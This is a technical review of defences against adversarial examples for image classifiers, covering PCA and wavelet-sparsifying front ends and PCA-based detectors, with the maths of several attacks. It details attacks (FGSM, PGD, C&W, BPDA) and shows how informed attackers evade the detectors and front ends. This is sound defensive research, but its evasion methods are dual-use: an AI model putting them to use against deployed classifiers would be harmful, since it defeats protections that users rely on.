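# Sparsifying front ends and learned detectors as defences against adversarial examples

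## What an adversarial example is and where the two defences act

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. A classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "panda" or "gibbon" for a photograph, or "harmless" or "malware" for a file. This report covers two of the many kinds of defence that researchers have proposed. A front end processes the input before it reaches the classifier and is meant to remove most of the attacker's change. A detector is a model meant to distinguish altered inputs from legitimate ones, so that the system can reject the altered ones instead of classifying them.

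The phenomenon became known around 2013. Biggio, Corona and colleagues used gradients to get malicious PDF files past malware classifiers in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2013, posted online in 2017). Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), and found them very close to every image they tried, for every image network they studied. The best-known example is in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). The network GoogLeNet correctly labels a photograph "panda", but labels it "gibbon" with high confidence after each colour value is changed by 0.007 on the network's scale, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record.

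### Budgets and norms

"Slightly" needs a number. What people really care about is whether a human would still give the same answer, and Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, write this into their definition by treating the human as a second classifier whose label must not change. Nobody can compute that condition, so experiments replace it with a distance. The attacker may pick any altered input x′ whose distance from the original x is at most ε, the perturbation budget. Four measures of the change e = x′ − x are in common use:

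- ℓ∞, the largest absolute value of any single entry of e;
- ℓ2, the ordinary Euclidean length of e;
- ℓ1, the sum of the absolute values of the entries;
- ℓ0, the number of entries that differ from zero.

Most of the experiments use one of three image collections. MNIST holds 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 × 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images, each 32 × 32 pixels, in ten classes such as trucks and airplanes. ImageNet holds much larger photographs, and its standard task has 1,000 classes. MNIST is the easiest of the three to defend, and Carlini and Wagner (2017) warn against judging a defence on MNIST alone in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*.

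A CIFAR-10 image consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, each between 0 and 255. The usual ℓ∞ budget on this dataset is 8/255, with pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. It lets the attacker change each number by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the range, so a red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. If every number changes by the full 8 levels, the total change has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, an ℓ1 size of about 96 and an ℓ0 size of 3,072. Turning a single greyscale pixel from black to white gives a change of size 1 in all four norms, which is tiny in ℓ0 but the maximum possible in ℓ∞. Robustness in one norm is therefore weak evidence of robustness in another.

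A budget can also be too large to be meaningful. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that an ℓ∞ budget above 0.5 lets the attacker turn any image uniform grey. Real attackers, moreover, do not have to stay within a norm bound. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call norm-bounded attacks a highly limited model of real threats, but argue that they are worth studying because a system that fails against them will almost certainly fail against less restricted attackers.

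### Why small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues offered an explanation that most of the work on front ends starts from. Take a classifier that computes a score wᵀx, a weighted sum of the input's N entries, and decides between two classes by the sign of the score. Adding a change e moves the score by wᵀe, the sum of the products wᵢeᵢ. If no entry of e may exceed ε in size, each product is at most ε|wᵢ|, and the attacker reaches that maximum in every entry at once by choosing

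e = ε · sgn(w),

that is, +ε where the weight is positive and −ε where it is negative. The score then moves by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. With an average absolute weight of m, this comes to εmN. The budget per pixel stays the same as images get larger, while the shift grows in proportion to the number of pixels.

If every weight has magnitude 0.05 and ε is 8/255, the worst-case shift is about 1.2 for an input of MNIST's size (784 numbers), 4.8 for CIFAR-10's, and 420 for a colour photograph of 299 × 299 pixels. Random noise of the same size does far less harm because its contributions mostly cancel, whereas those of an adversarial change all push the same way. If the attacker picks each sign by coin toss, the typical shift for the CIFAR-10 input is about 0.09, some 55 times smaller than the worst case.

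Deep networks consist largely of linear pieces, although they are not linear overall. Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends*, observe that convolutions and average pooling are linear, and that the common ReLU unit (which passes positive values and blocks negative ones) switches between two linear regimes. As long as a small change to x switches few ReLUs, the network behaves near x like a linear score with weights that depend on x.

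How far this holds is disputed. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, offer a rival account, summarised by Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*. They argue that if wᵀe grows with the dimension, so does the clean score wᵀx, so growth alone proves nothing. They also constructed classes of images on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. They attribute adversarial examples to a class boundary that lies close to the data and at a slight tilt to it, so that a short step off the data crosses the boundary. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) raises a different challenge. It traced the straight line from an image to its adversarial version and found that the line crosses many linear pieces of the network, more than lines in random directions tend to.

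That last result rules out the strict version of the explanation, in which the network is exactly linear around the input. It is weaker evidence against the approximate version, since neighbouring linear pieces can have similar slopes. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, measured the score of the attacker's chosen class along the same kind of line for 1,000 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found it close to linear, with a correlation above 0.9. The linear picture is probably a decent local approximation rather than a full account of where adversarial examples come from.

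### Three standard attacks

Training a network means adjusting its weights θ to lower a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that is large when the network gives little probability to the correct label y. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the input x to raise the loss. To choose the direction of the change, the attacker uses the gradient ∇ₓL, which lists how quickly the loss rises with each entry of x.

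**FGSM**, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sgn(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Every entry moves by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. For a linear classifier, this is exactly the worst-case change derived above. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a linear model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s, and at ε = 0.25 the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

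**PGD**, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps of size α:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sgn(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

The operation Π moves any entry outside the budget back to its edge. For an ℓ2 budget, the attacker follows the gradient, scaled to a fixed length, instead of its signs. Mądry and colleagues start PGD from a random point within the budget and argue that it finds roughly the worst point any gradient-based attack can find. For each of several test images, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. They acknowledge that this evidence is not proof, because an isolated, much worse point could still exist.

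**The C&W attack**, from Carlini and Wagner's 2016 paper, drops the fixed budget and looks for the smallest change that works:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · ℓ(x′), with ℓ(x′) = max( max_{i≠t} Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

Here Z(x′)ᵢ is the network's raw score (its logit) for class i, before the network converts scores into probabilities, and t is the label the attacker wants. The term ℓ falls as the score for t rises relative to the highest other score, and κ sets the margin by which the attacker wants t to exceed that score. A binary search finds a value of c that keeps the change small while the attack still succeeds, and a change of variables, x′ = ½(tanh(u) + 1), keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1. Using raw scores matters because, with a loss built on probabilities, Carlini and Wagner measured gradients of about 2⁻²⁰ around the clean image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example, so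 no single c could balance the two terms throughout the search. Their attack succeeded on every image against defensive distillation, which had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Some later papers instead use "C&W" to mean PGD within a fixed budget using this loss.

The C&W formula describes a targeted attack, in which the attacker chooses the wrong label. FGSM and PGD as written are untargeted, so any wrong label will do. To make them targeted, the attacker takes steps that lower the loss for the chosen label t. An attacker can also get an untargeted example by running a targeted attack on every wrong class and keeping the result closest to the original input.

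### Transfer and what the attacker knows

All three attacks need the network's gradients, but keeping the network secret gives limited protection because adversarial examples often transfer: an example made for one model often fools another, even one with a different design and different training data. An attacker without access can therefore train a substitute model, make adversarial examples for it, and use them against the secret network. Szegedy and colleagues measured transfer between six MNIST models. Examples made for one linear classifier fooled a similar one 87.1% of the time, while the rate for some other pairings was only 2%. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) reports that later work links transfer to how well the perturbation aligns with the second model's weights, and that related architectures share similar perturbations.

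Carlini and Wagner's 2017 paper on detectors sorts attackers by what they know about the defence. A zero-knowledge attacker does not know the defence exists, and so attacks the bare classifier. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the defence's design and how it was trained, but not its trained parameters, and so has to make adversarial examples on a substitute model and rely on them transferring to the real one. A perfect-knowledge attacker knows everything, including the parameters, and can build an adaptive attack, which is designed against that particular defence.

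A defence must be tested against the perfect-knowledge attacker, partly because designs leak. Security engineers have long followed Kerckhoffs' principle, which says that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except a replaceable key is public. Carlini and colleagues add that a defence that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one with less, but surviving a less informed attacker shows nothing about a better informed one. They consider a zero-knowledge test a bare minimum. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, hold that even the weakest credible attacker should know the architecture and the training algorithm and be able to query the model.

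Standard attacks can also fail because a defence makes the gradients useless, even though adversarial examples remain as plentiful as before. This is called gradient masking. An attacker who knows about the step that obstructs the gradients can work around it, for instance by replacing it with a smooth approximation when computing gradients (a technique known as BPDA).

### The rival: adversarial training

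Both families of defence measure themselves against adversarial training, which attacks the network while it learns and teaches it the correct labels for the altered inputs. Mądry and colleagues write the goal as

min over θ of E[ max over allowed e of L(θ, x + e, y) ],

where E is the average over the data. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which they solve approximately with PGD, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the results. A weak inner attack is not enough. Networks that they trained against FGSM at large budgets learned to handle FGSM's narrow range of examples and had no resistance to PGD.

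The method works but has drawbacks. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, their 2017 network correctly labelled 45.8% of images under a 20-step PGD attack, which later networks have surpassed. Its accuracy on clean images was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training. Training used seven gradient steps to attack each example before updating the network, which takes roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training. The network also had to be ten times wider than the standard one to get the best results. Because training uses attacks with one norm and one budget, protection against other kinds of change is weaker.

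### Where the two defences sit

A front end goes between the input and the classifier. The attacker supplies x + e, and the classifier receives only the front end's output, f(x + e). According to the linear explanation, the harm comes from thousands of small changes adding up across N dimensions. The content of a natural image mostly fits into far fewer dimensions, so if f projects the input onto those, it should keep the image and discard most of the changes. The system still gives an answer for every input.

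Front ends were attractive because they don't need adversarial examples. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues keep conventional training. Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Coding Frontend for Robust Neural Networks*, train on clean images only and also hope for protection that does not depend on the choice of norm. Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2017), in *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations*, stress that a front end works with many kinds of classifier and can be combined with adversarial training. Some of these defences also change the classifier. Bhagoji and colleagues train a new one on the transformed data, and Bakiskan and colleagues train theirs jointly with part of the front end.

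A detector leaves the input unchanged and adds "reject" to the possible answers. In the design of Metzen and colleagues, a small subnetwork branches off from one of the classifier's inner layers and estimates the probability that the input is adversarial. They train the classifier in the normal way, freeze its weights, generate one adversarial version of each training image, and train the subnetwork to distinguish the adversarial images from the originals. In this basic form, the adversarial examples need to be generated only once, against a fixed classifier, and the accuracy of the classifier's own labels on clean images does not change. They intended the detector for a partly autonomous system that hands control to a person when it flags an input. False alarms are a drawback, since each legitimate input that the detector flags goes unanswered. An attacker who knows about the detector has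 to fool both models with the same small change.

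## Reducing the input to its principal components

The simplest front end of this kind finds the smaller space with principal component analysis (PCA). With each training image represented as a point in N-dimensional space, PCA finds the directions in which the points vary most. It subtracts the average image from every training image, then computes the covariance matrix of the N pixel values. The eigenvectors v₁, …, v_N of this matrix are the principal components, which are perpendicular unit vectors, and the eigenvalue λᵢ is the variance of the images along vᵢ. The components are ordered from largest variance to smallest, and the variance usually falls quickly. On MNIST, Bhagoji and colleagues needed only 331 of the 784 components to retain 99% of the total variance.

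An image x, less the average, is the sum of all N components, each multiplied by a coefficient vᵢᵀx. The front end keeps the first K coefficients and drops the others, with the same K directions for every image. It can pass on the result in two forms. One is the bare list of K numbers, on which the defender trains a smaller classifier. The other maps the numbers back into an image,

Πx = (v₁ᵀx)v₁ + … + (v_Kᵀx)v_K,

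which again has N pixels but has lost some fine detail. Convolutional networks need this second form, because they slide small filters across neighbouring pixels and a list of coefficients has no neighbours.

### Why dropping components might help

Bhagoji and colleagues start from a linear classifier with weights w. A component influences the score through its weight times its typical coefficient, which is about √λᵢ, where λᵢ is the variance of the images along that component. For a low-variance component to be useful, training has to give it a large weight, roughly in proportion to 1/√λᵢ. Suppose that images vary by about 1 along one component and by about 0.01 along another, and that both are equally useful for classification. The second then gets 100 times the weight of the first, so an attacker can shift the score as much by moving an image 0.01 along the second as by moving it 1 along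 the first. Dropping the low-variance components should therefore lose a little information useful for classification but greatly reduce how far an attacker can shift the score with a small change.

They trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates classes with as wide a margin as possible, on MNIST and checked its weights. Many of the lowest-variance components did have large weights, but the first component, which has the highest variance, had the largest weight of all because it lines up with the difference between the class averages.

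Bhagoji and colleagues argue that ordinary training does not in practice teach a network to ignore these components, because it does not optimise for robustness. The network could learn to do so by itself, since its first layer is already a linear map.

### What the first experiments found

Bhagoji and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST and on smartphone data, which consist of 561 features computed from motion sensors as people walked, sat, lay down and so on. Their classifiers were linear SVMs and fully connected networks with two or three hidden layers. They attacked the whole pipeline with full knowledge of it, which is easy because PCA is linear and gradients pass straight through it. They meant the defence to push adversarial examples further from the original inputs, not to make them hard to compute.

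The table gives the share of correctly classified inputs for which the attack succeeded.

| Classifier and data | Attack and budget | Without PCA | With PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM, MNIST | optimal, ℓ2 = 0.5 | 99.0% | 19.8% (K = 80) |
| Two-layer network, MNIST | FGSM, ℓ∞ = 0.05 | 41.6% | 10.1% (K = 40) |
| Two-layer network, MNIST | FGSM, ℓ∞ = 0.11 | 91.6% | 48.9% (K = 40) |
| Two-layer network, MNIST | C&W, ℓ2 = 1.0 | about 65% | 29.5% (K = 40) |
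| Two-layer network, MNIST | C&W, ℓ2 = 1.5 | about 90% | 63.8% (K = 40) |
| Linear SVM, smartphone data | optimal, ℓ2 = 0.5 | 77.3% | 48.3% (K = 70) |

The reported overall effect was a twofold reduction in attack success, with a loss of 0.5 to 2% in clean accuracy. For example, keeping 40 components (K = 40) lowered the two-layer network's clean accuracy from 97.5% to 96.7%. For the SVM on MNIST, the choice of K was fairly clear because accuracy hardly rose above 80 components and robustness hardly improved below 60. A variant that shrinks low-variance components instead of deleting them did about as well as PCA or slightly better.

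The protection weakens as the attacker's budget grows, and it depends heavily on what the attacker knows. An attacker who was unaware of the front end and made examples for the original SVM, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, succeeded only 2% of the time against the version with K = 80. An attacker who knew everything succeeded about ten times as often.

Bhagoji and colleagues themselves found that PCA brought only a marginal improvement on a convolutional network with 98.9% accuracy on MNIST. They suspected that PCA removes local information that convolutional layers rely on.

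### The retest on 26 models

Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the two-layer network in 2017 and trained 26 versions on MNIST, keeping between 9 and 784 principal components. Versions with more than 25 components reached at least 97% accuracy. They then ran targeted C&W attacks with full knowledge of each model and recorded the average ℓ2 size of the change needed. Reducing the input made attacks harder, at least for this kind of network. The version that was hardest to attack kept 25 components, and the changes needed to fool it were nearly three times as large as those for the version that kept all 784.

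But PCA improved on a weak starting point. Almost any ordinary convolutional network with no defence was harder to fool than the best PCA model, and more accurate, at about 99.5%. Changing the architecture would therefore have made a digit classifier more robust than adding PCA did.

This comparison still mixes the effect of the architecture with that of the front end. To separate them, Carlini and Wagner used the second form of PCA, which maps each image back to pixels, and trained a convolutional network on the results. The network reached 99% accuracy with 25 or more components, but it was no more robust than the same kind of network trained on the original images.

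### Why projection leaves the attack intact

Any change e is the sum of a part inside the retained space, Πe, and a part outside it, (I − Π)e. The front end deletes the second part. This is very effective against random noise, which spreads evenly over all directions. With K = 25 and N = 784, the front end shrinks random noise to about √(25/784), or 18%, of its original length.

An attacker who knows Π can keep the whole perturbation inside the retained space, where the front end removes none of it. For a linear classifier with weights w behind the front end, a perturbation e changes the score by wᵀΠe = (Πw)ᵀe. With an ℓ2 budget of ε, the best perturbation points along Πw and shifts the score by ε‖Πw‖₂. The defender therefore gains only if Πw is shorter than the old weights, relative to the margin between the classes. Removing large weights on low-variance components helps. But the classifier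 must keep substantial weights on the components that separate the classes, and an attacker can use those same components to move an image from one class to another. The SVM's large weight on the first component was a sign of this. A convolutional network may depend less on low-variance components to begin with, which would explain why it gained nothing, though these experiments don't test that.

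The trade-off is easier when a model has only one class to represent, so *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection* (Lo, Oza and Patel, 2021) could apply a much more drastic PCA to its networks' hidden features.

*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) supports the view that attacks occupy few dimensions, but not the ones PCA discards. It describes a way to compute, from a network's parameters, a small subspace in which adversarial changes to a given input should lie. Removing the part of the changes that lies in this subspace cut attack success from 28.01% to 9.20%, while doing the same with a random subspace of equal size cut it only to 25.42%. The relevant directions thus depend on the trained network. PCA's directions are computed from the images alone, before the classifier is trained, and the classifier then has its own sensitive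 directions within the space PCA keeps.

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) measured how many dimensions a class fills as (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of its covariance matrix. This equals N if the variance is the same in all N directions and 1 if it lies in a single direction. The real images of a CIFAR-10 class fill about 10 dimensions. The images that a standard network assigns to the class with over 90% confidence, most of which look like noise to a person, fill about 3,060 of the 3,072. If a "cat" region extends along nearly every dimension, a photograph of a dog is never far from it. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions had higher robust accuracy. This is a correlation, but in a toy model with ellipsoids, the distance to a region also falls as its dimension rises.

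PCA reduces the dimension of the classifier's input, but the attacker still works with the original pixels. A classifier that receives a projection from N dimensions to K ignores the other N − K directions, so changing an image along any of them doesn't change its label. The region of pixel space labelled "cat" therefore still extends in all those directions. To shrink it, the system would have to reject images that lie too far from the retained space, which is the idea behind using PCA as a detector.

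### Late components as a detector

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, divided each PCA coefficient by its standard deviation in the training data, so that all coefficients vary by about the same amount for clean images. For each image, they then computed the variance of the late coefficients, from the 700th onward on MNIST and from the 2,500th onward on CIFAR-10. This variance tended to be much larger for adversarial images than for clean ones.

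The detector's AUROC is the probability that a random adversarial image gets a higher value than a random clean one (50% is guessing). Against FGSM, it was 100% on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Against a many-step attack, it was 100%, 92.8% and 92.4% on the same datasets, in that order. Another attack tried to evade the detector by adding a penalty to keep the late variance within one standard deviation of the clean average. It found no adversarial digits on MNIST and failed for 92% of the CIFAR-10 images.

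On MNIST, every FGSM image lay more than ten billion standard deviations from the clean average. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the border pixels, which are almost always exactly zero because MNIST digits sit in the middle of the frame. The last 74 components consist mostly of these pixels and account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance. An ordinary attack changes the border pixels slightly, and dividing by a standard deviation close to zero makes that change enormous. The detector was therefore picking up changes to the border, and an attacker can evade it by leaving those pixels unchanged.

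On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between natural images and C&W examples. Hendrycks and Gimpel's 92.8%, which seems to contradict this, came from a test with a different attack. They changed pixels in fixed steps and kept only images that reached over 50% confidence in the wrong class, whereas C&W searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. The cruder changes probably left more of a trace in the late components.

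An attacker who knows about the detector can reuse the attack that worked against the front end. Carlini and Wagner generated examples that changed only the first K components. This leaves the late coefficients, and therefore their variance, the same as in the clean image.

Several papers have nevertheless returned to the idea. *Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Detection* (2022) argues for using the least significant components: if the attacker's change is independent of the image, it adds its own variance to λᵢ, and the addition is most noticeable where λᵢ is small. The premise fails if the attacker avoids those components. In *Principal Component Properties of Adversarial Samples* (2020), Jere, Herbig and colleagues extended PCA detection to ImageNet by treating the rows of a single image as the data. They rebuilt the image from fewer and fewer components and recorded the number of components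 at which the network's label changed, along with its confidence at that point. A classifier trained on these two numbers detected 93.36% of adversarial images across three networks and three attacks, but none of the attacks took the detector into account. A follow-up, *PCA as a defense*, reports that a defence based on the same two numbers works well against C&W and less well against FGSM.

### Projections with a guarantee

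PCA picks the K directions that reproduce the training images with the least error and pays no attention to how far an attacker can push along them. Awasthi, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Low Dimensional Representations*, add that requirement. For an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the furthest that an attacker can move the projected image is

max ‖Πe‖₂ = ε · ‖Π‖_{∞→2},

and an attacker can reach this distance from any starting image. The number ‖Π‖_{∞→2} equals the largest ℓ1 size of any vector of length 1 in the retained space. A direction that consists of a single pixel has an ℓ1 size of 1. One spread evenly over all 784 pixels of an MNIST image, such as overall brightness, has an ℓ1 size of 28, because small changes to every pixel add up along it. A robust projection is therefore one whose space contains only fairly sparse directions. For a K-dimensional space the number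 lies between √K and √N. Finding the best such space is computationally intractable, but they give a polynomial-time algorithm that comes within a constant factor on both error and robustness.

A small ‖Π‖_{∞→2} limits how far the projected image moves, but a guarantee also requires a classifier whose label provably stays the same under a move of that size. Awasthi, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations*, obtain such a classifier by randomised smoothing, which classifies many copies of the input with Gaussian noise added and returns the most frequent label. The frequency of that label is used to calculate an ℓ2 radius within which, with high probability, no attack can change the answer. More noise gives a larger radius but obscures the image. Projection helps because it removes much of this noise. With the top 200 components of each colour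 channel, the defender can add up to √(1024/200), or about 2.3, times as much noise for the same damage to the image.

On CIFAR-10, adding PCA to smoothing improved the trade-off between clean accuracy and certified robustness. The earlier smoothing method could certify at least 35% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 with about 50% clean accuracy, while the version with PCA certified the same share with about 65%. The earlier method remained better at very small radii, since PCA loses some information. Both methods also used adversarial training, so PCA was one of several parts of the defence.

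Dividing the ℓ2 radius by ‖Π‖_{∞→2} gives the ℓ∞ radius. The sparse projection lowers this norm from √3072 ≈ 55.4 to 30.2, so an ℓ2 radius of 1 gives an ℓ∞ radius of 0.033 instead of 0.018. However, the improved bound applies to the coefficients of the discrete cosine transform, the wave patterns used in JPEG compression, and not to pixels. Brightening every pixel of one colour channel by the usual 8/255 changes only one of those coefficients, but by about 1.0, thirty times the radius in the example.

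*Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Steunou, Druilhe and Saue, 2025) tests sparse directions without smoothing. It compares ordinary PCA with a sparse version in which each component uses about 5% of the pixels, with the same small network behind both. On MNIST under FGSM with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, accuracy stayed above 95% with the sparse version and fell below 80% with ordinary PCA. At 0.2, the sparse version still had around 70% accuracy, while ordinary PCA was close to chance. The sparse version was also more robust on a two-class CIFAR-10 task, airplanes against frogs, though only slightly under an attack that uses no gradients. These results agree with the theory, but the experiments compare the two front ends only with each other, not with the unprotected convolutional network that had beaten PCA in 2017.

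Bhagoji and colleagues had hoped that adding adversarial training would close the remaining gap. *Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability* (Rao, Lakshminarayanan and Rajkumar, 2025) tested that combination on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, which contains clothing images in the same format. Rao and colleagues built PCA into the input layer, widened the network to make up for the lost capacity, and trained it against PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. Accuracy fell significantly on clean images and under attack. They suspect that the two methods conflict in general, because adversarial training moves the network's internal boundaries away from the data, whereas PCA favours planes that pass close to it. However, they used one unusual architecture, so the result may not carry over to others.

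## Keeping only the largest wavelet coefficients

PCA keeps the same K directions for every image, whereas the front end proposed by Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2018) chooses directions separately for each image. They worked out the theory for linear classifiers in *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers*, and Gopalakrishnan and colleagues extended it to neural networks. They wanted a defence whose benefit they could calculate, because earlier front ends had been supported only by experiments.

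### The procedure

The front end needs a basis of N perpendicular patterns of length 1, ψ₁, …, ψ_N, called atoms in signal processing. As with principal components, any image x is the sum of all N atoms, each multiplied by its coefficient ψₖᵀx. In a wavelet basis, the atoms are patches of light and dark in many sizes and positions. Large atoms capture the broad layout, and small ones capture edges and fine detail. Where the image is flat, the small atoms have coefficients close to zero, so a few large coefficients account for most of a typical picture.

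For each input, the front end

1. computes all N coefficients,
2. keeps the K with the largest absolute values and sets the others to zero,
3. adds up the K remaining atoms, each times its coefficient, to get an image again.

The defender then retrains the classifier on images processed this way. The K coefficients kept for an image x are its support, and ρ = K/N is the sparsity level. At ρ = 2%, the front end keeps 15 coefficients for a 784-pixel MNIST digit.

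Unlike principal components, wavelet atoms need no training data, and the front end selects them separately for each image, so it keeps different atoms for a "1" and an "8". Fifteen well-chosen atoms can therefore produce a recognisable digit, even though no fixed set of 15 would work for all digits. The drawback is that an attacker can try to change which coefficients the front end keeps, as well as their values.

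### When the support is safe

Suppose the attacker adds a change e with no entry larger than ε. The k-th coefficient then moves by ψₖᵀe. This is a weighted sum of small changes, like the score of a linear classifier, so it can move by at most ε‖ψₖ‖₁. Let M be the largest ℓ1 norm of any atom. Suppose also that the image is exactly K-sparse, meaning that every coefficient outside the support is zero, and let λ be the size of the smallest coefficient inside it. After the attack, each coefficient inside the support is still at least λ − εM, and each one outside is at most εM. The support therefore stays the same if λ − εM > εM, or

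λ/ε > 2 · max‖ψₖ‖₁.

When this holds, the classifier receives the original image plus P(e), the part of the attacker's change that lies in the space spanned by the K atoms that were kept.

Like the robust projections of Awasthi and colleagues, the condition favours atoms concentrated on few pixels, because their ℓ1 norms are small. Marzi and colleagues therefore expect wavelets to work better than the discrete cosine transform, whose wave patterns cover the whole image. A smaller K also helps, because it makes the smallest surviving coefficient larger, but it discards more of the image.

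Real images are only approximately sparse, so the largest discarded coefficient is not zero. An attacker only has to close the gap between it and the smallest surviving coefficient, which makes the support easier to change than the formula implies. The condition is hard to meet even for exactly sparse images. In the Haar basis, the simplest wavelet basis, an atom that covers a 4 × 4 block evenly has an ℓ1 norm of 4. With ε = 0.2, every surviving coefficient would have to exceed 1.6, and a pure white block gives a coefficient of only 4.

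Gopalakrishnan and colleagues also compared the supports before and after attacks on MNIST, and found that the condition held approximately for most images. But the distribution of overlap between the two supports was almost the same whether the defence failed or succeeded, so changes in support probably don't explain most of the failures. An attacker can also defeat the defence by altering the coefficients that survive.

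### How far the score can move

Take a linear classifier with weights w and assume that the support does not change. Let P(w) be the part of w that lies in the space of the surviving atoms:

P(w) = sum over k in the support of (ψₖᵀw)ψₖ.

An attack e then moves the score by wᵀP(e), which equals P(w)ᵀe. How large this gets depends on what the attacker knows:

- Without a front end, the best attack is ε · sgn(w), up to an overall sign, and it moves the score by ε‖w‖₁.
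- An attacker who knows w but ignores the front end uses the same attack, which now moves the score by ε|sgn(w)ᵀP(w)|.
- An attacker who knows about the front end uses ε · sgn(P(w)) and moves the score by ε‖P(w)‖₁.

Marzi and colleagues call the unaware attacker "semi-white box" and the informed attacker "white box". The informed attacker can always do at least as much damage, because ε · sgn(P(w)) is the most damaging perturbation once the support is fixed.

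### A four-pixel example

The Haar basis for a strip of four pixels has four atoms. Let the image be x = (0.8, 0.8, 0.2, 0.2), a bright half next to a dark half, and let the weights be w = (2, −1, 1, −1).

| Atom | Coefficient of x | Coefficient of w | ℓ1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ψ₁ = (1, 1, 1, 1)/2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| ψ₂ = (1, 1, −1, −1)/2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 2 |
| ψ₃ = (1, −1, 0, 0)/√2 | 0 | 2.12 | 1.41 |
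| ψ₄ = (0, 0, 1, −1)/√2 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The classifier computes wᵀx − 0.4 and classifies the image by the sign of the result. For this image the score is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. The attacker wants to make the score negative with ε = 0.1.

Without a front end, the attacker moves each pixel by 0.1 against the sign of its weight and submits (0.7, 0.9, 0.1, 0.3). Since ‖w‖₁ = 5, the score falls by 0.5 to −0.1, and the label flips.

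Now suppose the same strip passes through a front end with K = 2 before reaching the classifier. Its coefficients are 1.0, 0.6, −0.14 and −0.14. The front end drops the two small ones and rebuilds (0.8, 0.8, 0.2, 0.2) exactly, so the attack has no effect. The attack changed only the coefficients of ψ₃ and ψ₄, where the classifier has its largest weights and the original image's coefficients are zero.

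An informed attacker calculates that P(w) = (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) and darkens the first two pixels, submitting (0.7, 0.7, 0.2, 0.2). The front end passes this input on unchanged. The score falls from 0.4 to 0.3, a fifth of the drop without the defence, and the label stays the same.

The smallest surviving coefficient is 0.6 and the largest ℓ1 norm is 2, so the condition guarantees the support for ε below 0.6/4 = 0.15. This is conservative, since no change smaller than about 0.25 can swap an atom here. Just above that point, the defence fails. With ε = 0.26, the attacker can submit (0.54, 1.00, 0.46, 0.46), whose coefficient on ψ₃ (−0.33) is larger in magnitude than the one on ψ₂ (0.31). The front end then discards part of the real image and keeps the attacker's pattern, and the score drops to about −0.48. With the support fixed, the same ε could have lowered the score only to 0.14.

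### The theorems

To estimate the protection expected for other weights, Marzi and colleagues treat the entries of w as independent random numbers with mean and median zero and average absolute value μ. Without a front end, the attack then shifts the score by about εμN.

For the unaware attacker, they prove that the shift falls to about εμK, which is K/N of its original size. Summing (sgn(w)ᵀψₖ)(ψₖᵀw) over all N atoms gives exactly ‖w‖₁, or about μN, so each atom contributes μ on average and keeping K atoms leaves about μK. At ρ = 2%, only a fiftieth of the shift would remain.

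This result applies to large K. For K = 15 and normally distributed weights, the paper's bound on the variance allows a single classifier a typical deviation of about 40% from the average. In the four-pixel example, K/N is one half, but the shift happened to fall to zero.

For the informed attacker, the starting point is the bound

ε‖P(w)‖₁ ≤ ε · sum over k in the support of |ψₖᵀw| · ‖ψₖ‖₁.

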